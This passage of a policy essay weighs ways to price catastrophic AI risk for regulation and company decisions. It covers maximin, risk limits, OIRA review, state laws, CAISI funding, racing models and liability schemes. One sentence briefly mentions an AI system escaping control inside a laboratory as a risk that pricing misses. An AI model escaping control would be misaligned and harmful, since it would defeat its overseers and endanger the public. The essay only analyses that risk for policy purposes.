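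Another rival is the maximin rule, under which people choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Sunstein's 2024 paper borrows an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner. Option A leads to either $100 or being shot, and option B to either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Someone with no idea of the odds should choose B.

The philosopher John Rawls thought the maximin rule suited only special situations, in which people can't estimate the probabilities, care little about gaining more than the safe option offers, and could hardly accept the worst outcome of the alternatives. An extinction risk clearly meets the last condition. But people care a lot about the benefits AI might bring, so the second condition fails unless the safe option offers most of the same benefits.

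In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) calls maximin a terrible idea for regulation in general, though attractive in a few circumstances. In the 2024 paper, he imagines a society that faces many possible catastrophes of unknown probability, as well as serious harms that are up to 90% likely. If it spent heavily to eliminate every possible catastrophe, it might have nothing left to address the likely harms. He finds maximin most sensible when one option's worst case is much worse than the other's and avoiding it doesn't mean giving up very large gains.

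Maximin also doesn't help with small changes in risk. The worst case is extinction whether its probability is 1.5% or 1.49%, so the rule gives the ministry no reason to buy a measure that removes one basis point. It gives no reason to refuse the company either, unless the company's model is the only thing that could cause extinction. The rule is more useful for deciding whether anyone should build a particular kind of system, if not building it would remove a danger completely.

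Critics are right that a price per basis point of risk reduction is useful only with some estimate of the reduction. Sunstein asks whether the chance that AI causes horrific harm within 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%, and doubts that anyone has a basis for choosing. But he thinks total ignorance is rare and that regulators can usually put the probability within a range. With a range, a price is often enough to make a decision. If regulators can't name even a range, and waiting for more evidence would be imprudent, Sunstein considers strong precautions reasonable.

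The third alternative is the British duty to reduce risk until going further would cost grossly more than it is worth. With a disproportion factor of ten, the company would have to remove its basis point of risk if it could do so for less than $50 billion, and it could not pay the treasury instead. This rule still depends on a price, but it requires far more of the company than the price alone would.

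The table compares these rules with a price that works in both directions. It leaves out maximin, which gives no answer in any of the cases.

| Case | Price of $5 billion | Limit of 1% on total risk | Duty, with a factor of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company offers $5 billion to add a basis point; risk is 1.5% | Accept | Refuse | Refuse if the company could remove it for under $50 billion |
| Same offer; risk is 0.5% | Accept | Allow, free of charge | Refuse if the company could remove it for under $50 billion |
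| $1 billion measure removes a basis point; risk is 0.5% | Buy | Not required | Required |
| $30 billion measure removes a basis point; risk is 0.5% | Reject | Not required | Required |
| $60 billion measure removes a basis point; risk is 1.5% | Reject | Required, unless a cheaper way exists | Not required |

The rules can be combined. Sunstein cites experiments in which people chose principles for distributing goods. Most preferred to maximise the average as long as nobody fell below a minimum, rather than simply maximise the average or do the best for the worst-off. A ministry could similarly set a limit on total risk that no payment can lift, and use a price to choose among measures once risk is below it. A disproportion factor that grows as the risk approaches the limit would avoid a sudden jump in the acceptable cost from $5 billion to any amount.

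Under such a system, the ministry would refuse the company while the risk was 1.5%. If the risk fell to 0.5%, the company would first have to take every precaution the duty required. Only then would the ministry need to decide whether to let it pay for a replacement measure.

The ministry would still have to choose the limit, and basing that choice on cost would again put a price on the risk. Suppose that lowering the limit from 1% to 0.9% would cost $300 billion, or $30 billion for each of the ten basis points removed. If the ministry keeps the limit at 1% because the lower one is too expensive, it has decided that removing a basis point is not worth $30 billion. It could avoid relying on cost by choosing a level that other countries would agree to, which would also partly answer the objection about consent.

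## How governments and laboratories could use a price

The United States already has an office that could apply a price for catastrophic risk. Since the early 1980s, the White House has required federal agencies to estimate the costs and benefits of most economically significant regulations. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) reviews those estimates before an agency can publish a rule. The requirement still applied in October 2026, as Leiserson describes in *Reforming regulation*, but it has done very little about catastrophes.

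### Why regulatory review misses catastrophes

Livermore blames the order in which agencies make decisions. An agency first decides what to work on, under pressure from courts, Congress, the president and interest groups, and only then compares costs and benefits. OIRA's staff can tell an agency that its rule costs too much, but nobody has the job of telling an agency that it should have written a rule. Suppose a rule on testing AI models would cost $1 billion and remove one basis point of risk. At Shulman and Thornley's cautious price the reduction is worth $65 billion, but if no agency proposes the rule, nobody in government compares the two figures.

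The courts add to the imbalance. Judges often strike down new rules when companies sue, but people who sue to get a rule written almost never win.

This would matter less if agencies regulated everything they could to win bigger budgets, as some economists think. Livermore doubts that they do, because an agency head earns no more for running a bigger agency, and expansion brings lawsuits and hostile hearings. He expects agencies to neglect catastrophes in particular, because most of the people at risk live abroad or haven't been born, so they can't vote. People also tend to ignore tiny probabilities, although a one-in-a-million yearly chance of an asteroid strike adds up to about 5% over 50,000 years. When he wrote in 2022, no agency had taken the lead on advanced AI.

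Livermore's remedy, which the Institute for Law and AI published, is a Catastrophic Risk Review that the president would order and OIRA would run. His draft order covers risks that "threaten the continued viability of the national community" and names AI among the possible causes. Each agency would send a working group its plan for finding such risks in its field. The group would take public comments and, within 300 days of the order, recommend new rules or laws. It could also recommend research funding. Once the government had dealt with the backlog, smaller reviews would follow periodically.

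OIRA has prodded agencies before. Under George W. Bush, it published a dozen "prompt letters" asking agencies to act, including one that urged the Food and Drug Administration to proceed with trans fat labels. Under Barack Obama, it had agencies re-examine their existing rules, and they found several hundred changes that were expected to save billions of dollars. Livermore admits that both efforts may have taken staff away from better work, and that OIRA has too few staff to add a review without more money. Leiserson's proposal to end the cost-benefit requirement for tax and benefit rules might free some of OIRA's staff, since those rules made up about half of the rules subject to its review between 2002 and 2023.

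Livermore doesn't propose a price, but a review that compared AI with asteroids and pandemics would need one. The nearest precedent is the social cost of carbon, a dollar estimate of the damage from greenhouse gas emissions, which agencies across the government have used. Officials set it without public comment or peer review, which drew criticism. The Obama and Biden administrations counted damage worldwide, while the first Trump administration counted only damage to the United States. A price for AI risk would probably also change from one administration to the next.

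The White House's *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation*, an executive order of 31 January 2025, revoked the 2023 version of Circular A-4, the general guidance on cost-benefit analysis, and reinstated the 2003 version, which remains in force. Under the 2003 version, agencies concentrate on costs and benefits to American citizens and residents and report effects abroad separately.

The same order set a ten-for-one rule, which requires an agency to find ten old regulations to eliminate for each new one it issues. A $10 billion regulation that removed a basis point of risk worth $65 billion could stall because the agency had too few old rules to give up. Livermore mentions similar criticism of a two-for-one rule from Trump's first term, which did not account for benefits. A review could still recommend research spending and new laws, since the ten-for-one rule doesn't cover them.

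### What state laws use instead of a price

The main American laws on catastrophic AI risk come from the states, whose rules OIRA doesn't review. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. New York's legislature first passed its RAISE Act with a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, and later rewrote the act largely to follow California's.

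Neither law limits the risk a company may create or sets how much it must spend to reduce it. Both require large developers to publish their safety frameworks and to report serious incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), fines can reach $1 million for a first violation once the act takes effect in January 2027. The act covers companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so that fine is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. Companies are fined for failing to publish or report, not for the risk they create.

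The definitions contain an exchange rate between lives and money, if their writers meant the deaths and the dollar losses to be equally bad. The same is true of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version), which defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The last row comes from the Delphi study of expert opinion.

| Definition | People | Damage | Damage per person |
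|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | 50 | $1 billion | $20 million |
| RAISE Act, as first passed | 100 | $1 billion | $10 million |
| OpenAI | Thousands | Hundreds of billions | About $100 million |
| Saeri and colleagues | 1 million | $100 billion | $100,000 |

The first two are close to the value of a statistical life that American agencies use, which may be a coincidence. A government couldn't put one price on "catastrophic risk" as California defines it, because one basis point of risk of a $1 billion accident is worth $100,000, while Jones's price for a basis point of extinction risk is 3.4 million times as much.

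### The price implied by a public budget

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, tests advanced AI models for the government. It had about $15 million in fiscal year 2026. IFP, an American think tank, estimates that CAISI would need $84 million a year to do everything the administration's AI plan asks of it. The largest item is $24.6 million for developing tests and standards. A limited version of this work would cost $26 million, close to the $27 million the president requested for 2027.

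The gap between $15 million and $84 million is $69 million a year, or $690 million over a decade. If the government doesn't spend the extra money, the price it implicitly puts on reducing risk depends on how much risk that money would remove.

| Reduction in risk from full funding | Price the government declines to pay |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 (0.1 basis points) | $6.9 billion per basis point |
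| 1 in 1 million (0.01 basis points) | $69 billion per basis point |
| 1 in 10 million (0.001 basis points) | $690 billion per basis point |

Someone who accepts Shulman and Thornley's $65 billion should want full funding if it would lower the chance of a global catastrophe by at least 1 in 940,000. At the ministry's price of $5 billion, the funding would have to lower that chance by about 1 in 72,000. RAND's studies use the same kind of break-even calculation.

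These prices are too high because CAISI's work has other benefits. Its staff also compare American models with Chinese ones and promote American standards abroad. If half the extra money went to such work, the prices in the table would halve. But testing reduces risk only if companies or officials act on the results, so even a reduction of 1 in a million might be too optimistic.

IFP also calculates that if the United States spent as large a share of its budget on AI testing as Britain does, CAISI would have $850 million a year, 57 times what it has now. Yet if governments paid according to national benefit, Britain would be less willing to pay than the United States, because a basis point of risk reduction is worth less than a tenth as much to Britain. Either the British government values something besides its own citizens' safety, such as influence over other countries' rules, or neither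 government has compared its spending with what the risk reduction is worth.

### Why a company's own price is too low

A company that thinks only of its owners' money will release a model if

Π > *q* × *F*

where Π is the profit, *q* is the added chance of catastrophe and *F* is what the company would lose in one. The public is better off with the release if

Π + *C* > *q* × *H*

where *C* is what customers gain beyond what they pay, and *H* is everyone's loss. Economists call the part of the loss that falls on other people an externality.

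Suppose a company worth $1 trillion has a model that adds one basis point of extinction risk. The company's expected loss is $100 million, so it would spend at most that much to remove the risk. At Jones's price, removing it is worth $340 billion to Americans, or 3,400 times as much. The company's managers might also count the lives of its employees and shareholders. At $1,000 each, 5,000 employees would add $5 million and 10 million shareholders would add $10 billion, which is one thirty-fourth of the national figure.

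Leaving out *C* has the opposite effect. A company won't spend $2 billion on a harmless medical model that would earn it $1 billion, even if patients would gain $50 billion. A price on risk doesn't solve this problem, which governments usually address with research grants and patents.

Some AI companies claim to put public welfare ahead of profit. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Lehr and Restrepo (2025) work out what such a company should charge. If it values both profit and welfare, it should charge closer to what the AI costs to supply, because the gains from wider use outweigh the effect on inequality. If it mainly wants to keep the labour market stable, it should charge more than the most profitable price in the short run.

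Their question is about living standards and jobs, but a company could treat misuse similarly. If every million users added a ten-thousandth of a basis point to the risk of extinction, then at Jones's price the company should add $34 to each customer's bill. This charge conflicts with the advice to charge less so that more people can use the model. It also does nothing about a system that escapes control inside the laboratory before it has any customers.

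Companies' published safety frameworks mostly rely on capability thresholds. A company commits to putting certain safeguards in place before release if tests show that a model could, for example, give serious help to someone making a biological weapon. Thresholds determine when a company acts, but not how much a safeguard is worth. Without a price on risk reduction, a company has no clear basis for deciding whether to spend another $500 million, or another month, on a model that has just met the required standard.

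### Racing under a shared risk

Competition can make a company ignore even its own losses. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two rivals, each of which could deploy a very powerful AI system first. The system costs *I* and is safe with probability π. If it is safe, the rival who deployed it gains *V* and, in the starkest version, the other gets nothing. If it isn't, both lose *D*. The expected results are

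- going first: π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*
- holding back: −(1 − π)*D*

The expected catastrophe is the same in both lines, so it cancels, and each rival does better by going first whenever π*V* is greater than *I*.

Suppose the system costs $100 billion, has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a catastrophe would cost each rival $100 trillion. Each will deploy once the prize is worth about $101 billion. A rival that counted its own expected loss of $1 trillion would wait until the prize reached $1.11 trillion, and a planner who counted both rivals' losses would wait until it reached $2.12 trillion. If the catastrophe were twice as bad, the last two figures would nearly double and the first wouldn't change. Tan calls the range between the first two figures the "suicide region". The planner's figure is too low for the real world because it leaves out losses to everyone except the two rivals.

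The cancellation depends on the strong assumption that if one rival holds back, the other will certainly deploy, and just as dangerously. If there is a 10% chance that neither would deploy, holding back avoids some of the danger, and the prize needed for a rival to go first doubles to about $202 billion. At a 50% chance, it is about $606 billion. Tan contrasts the model with one by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which rivals who haven't yet started racing can settle on restraint if the catastrophe would cost more than the winner gains. So the size of the catastrophe matters if each side has some reason to think the other might wait.

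A high price can even speed up the race. If each rival believes its own system has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe and the other's has 2%, at least one of them must be wrong, but each will think that going first removes a percentage point of risk. In the example, that reduction is worth $1 trillion, enough to justify deploying a system with no commercial value. Tan finds this reasoning in the public statements of several AI companies' leaders.

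### Five ways to apply a price

| Use of the price | Who pays first | Who bears the cost in the end |
|---|---|---|
| Test for public spending | The treasury | Taxpayers, or users of other services if the budget is fixed |
| Test for regulation | AI companies | Their customers, workers and shareholders |
| Tax on added risk | AI companies | The same people, although the treasury gains revenue |
| Liability after harm | The company at fault | Its shareholders, then the victims once its assets run out |
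| Internal rule for releases | The company that adopts it | Its shareholders, and customers who wait |

Public spending is the easiest case, because the government that sets the price also pays it. Using the price to test regulations would cover more measures, such as the 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei proposes, but the cost is harder to trace. Cordes (2026) points out in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* that the companies that initially pay for a rule may pass the cost on to customers through higher prices or to workers through lower wages. An agency would therefore have to work out who ultimately pays before claiming that AI companies do.

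A tax would charge a company for each basis point of risk its model adds. The rate should reflect the public's loss, which the ministry values at $20 billion per basis point, rather than the $5 billion it pays for reductions elsewhere. A company whose model adds half a basis point would then owe $10 billion. If a $3 billion precaution removed four-fifths of the risk, the company would take it, because its tax would fall by $8 billion to $2 billion. It would drop the model if it expected to earn less than $5 billion, the combined cost of the precaution and the tax. The advantage over regulation is that the company, which knows its own system best, looks for the cheapest precaution. But the ministry would need an estimate of the added risk for every release, and the company would dispute every estimate because each basis point would cost it $20 billion. A tax is also open to the objection that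 it sells permission to endanger people, unless the government also sets a limit on risk that companies cannot pay to exceed.

Liability avoids that argument, because courts assess damage that has already happened. It works badly when the damage exceeds the company's assets, and it could not be enforced after human extinction. A one-basis-point chance of a $10 trillion disaster has an expected cost of $1 billion, but a company with $1 trillion in assets stands to lose only $100 million on average.

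Tan would require a company to deposit collateral or issue a catastrophe bond in advance, and to forfeit the money if it deployed a system without an independent safety certificate, whether or not any harm followed. In his model, the company would make the same decision as the planner if the collateral were twice *D*, or $200 trillion in the example, which he accepts is impossible. But in his formula the company loses the money only if a catastrophe happens. If it loses the money whenever it deploys without a certificate, as his design requires, the collateral needs to be only twice the expected loss. That is $2 trillion at a 1% risk, which is still too much for a company to post, but $20 billion at a 0.01% risk, which a large AI company could post. A company with a certificate keeps its money however dangerous its system is, so the scheme depends on the people who issue certificates.

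He also proposes what he calls a windfall clause, which would make going first matter less by requiring the winner to share its gains with the loser. The loser's share would have to be about 48% at a 1% risk and about 8% at a risk of one basis point. Rival governments seem unlikely to keep such a promise to each other after one of them had won, but companies in the same country could sign an enforceable contract.

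A laboratory could set its own rule without legislation, announcing that it won't release a model unless the benefits exceed, say, $65 billion for each basis point of catastrophic risk the model adds. Its competitors could ignore the rule and take its customers, so the laboratory might do better to promise to follow it only if the others do. More modestly, a laboratory with $500 million for safety work could rank its projects by cost per basis point of risk reduced and fund the cheapest first, which wouldn't put it behind its competitors.

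### Choices in setting the price

Whoever sets a price has to decide whose lives count. The 2003 circular points towards a national price, but Cordes suggests a compromise for environmental rules. Americans would probably pay something to help people abroad, though less per dollar of benefit than to help each other, so analysts could treat the full worldwide benefit as an upper bound and then give less weight to the benefits to people abroad.

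Extinction would kill so many more foreigners than Americans that counting foreign lives would add a large sum to the price even if they were heavily discounted. If Americans gave a foreigner's life a tenth of the weight of their own, Jones's price would rise from $340 billion to about $1.1 trillion. A weight of only 4.4% would double the $340 billion.

Countries that share the cost of a measure, as Thornley suggests, could judge it against the sum of their national prices. At $65 billion for the United States and $4 billion for Britain, the joint price would be $69 billion per basis point. A government that expects to pay in proportion to its stated price has a reason to understate it. Agreeing on the shares beforehand, for instance by national income, would be safer. The countries could then fund measures whose cost per basis point is within the joint price.

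A range suits a figure this uncertain better than a single number. A ministry with a range of $5 billion to $65 billion could approve any proposal that passes at the low end, reject any that fails at the high end, and focus its analysts on the rest. Under this rule, the extra money for CAISI would be approved at once if it removed more than 1 in 72,000 of risk, and rejected if it removed less than 1 in 940,000.

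Prices also need review dates. Officials proposed no changes to the 2003 circular for twenty years, as Febrizio, Hay and Xie note in *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, and the version that replaced it lasted less than fifteen months. A formula could update the value of a basis point every year, as one does for the Department of Transportation's value of a statistical life. An office with a fixed budget should also check every year what the next available measure costs. For larger revisions, the process Livermore describes for the 2003 circular is a good model. Other agencies, the public and outside experts all commented on the draft, which he thinks helps explain why the circular lasted.

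Independent estimates of the risk will be hard to get, because competition makes laboratories keep what they know secret and, according to IFP, officials tend to receive sanitised briefings. CAISI is the obvious American body to estimate the risk, but the Department of Commerce also wants it to help American companies and standards succeed abroad, which is a reason for another body, perhaps OIRA, to check its figures.

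A regulator could use the price alongside two risk levels, an upper limit and a lower target. It could refuse any release that takes the total risk above the limit, use the price between the two levels, and ask nothing more of a company below the target. Starr proposed two such levels for nuclear power, as Khlaaf and Myers West describe. He set his design target far below the upper limit, at around a hundredth of the smallest risk that natural hazards pose to everyone.

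Tan argues for setting AI safeguards stricter than the best estimate suggests, because society can recover the gains it loses by waiting but can't recover from a catastrophe. That reasoning holds for lost output but not for patients who die before a treatment arrives, so a regulator who adds a margin of safety should count those deaths when deciding how large to make it.
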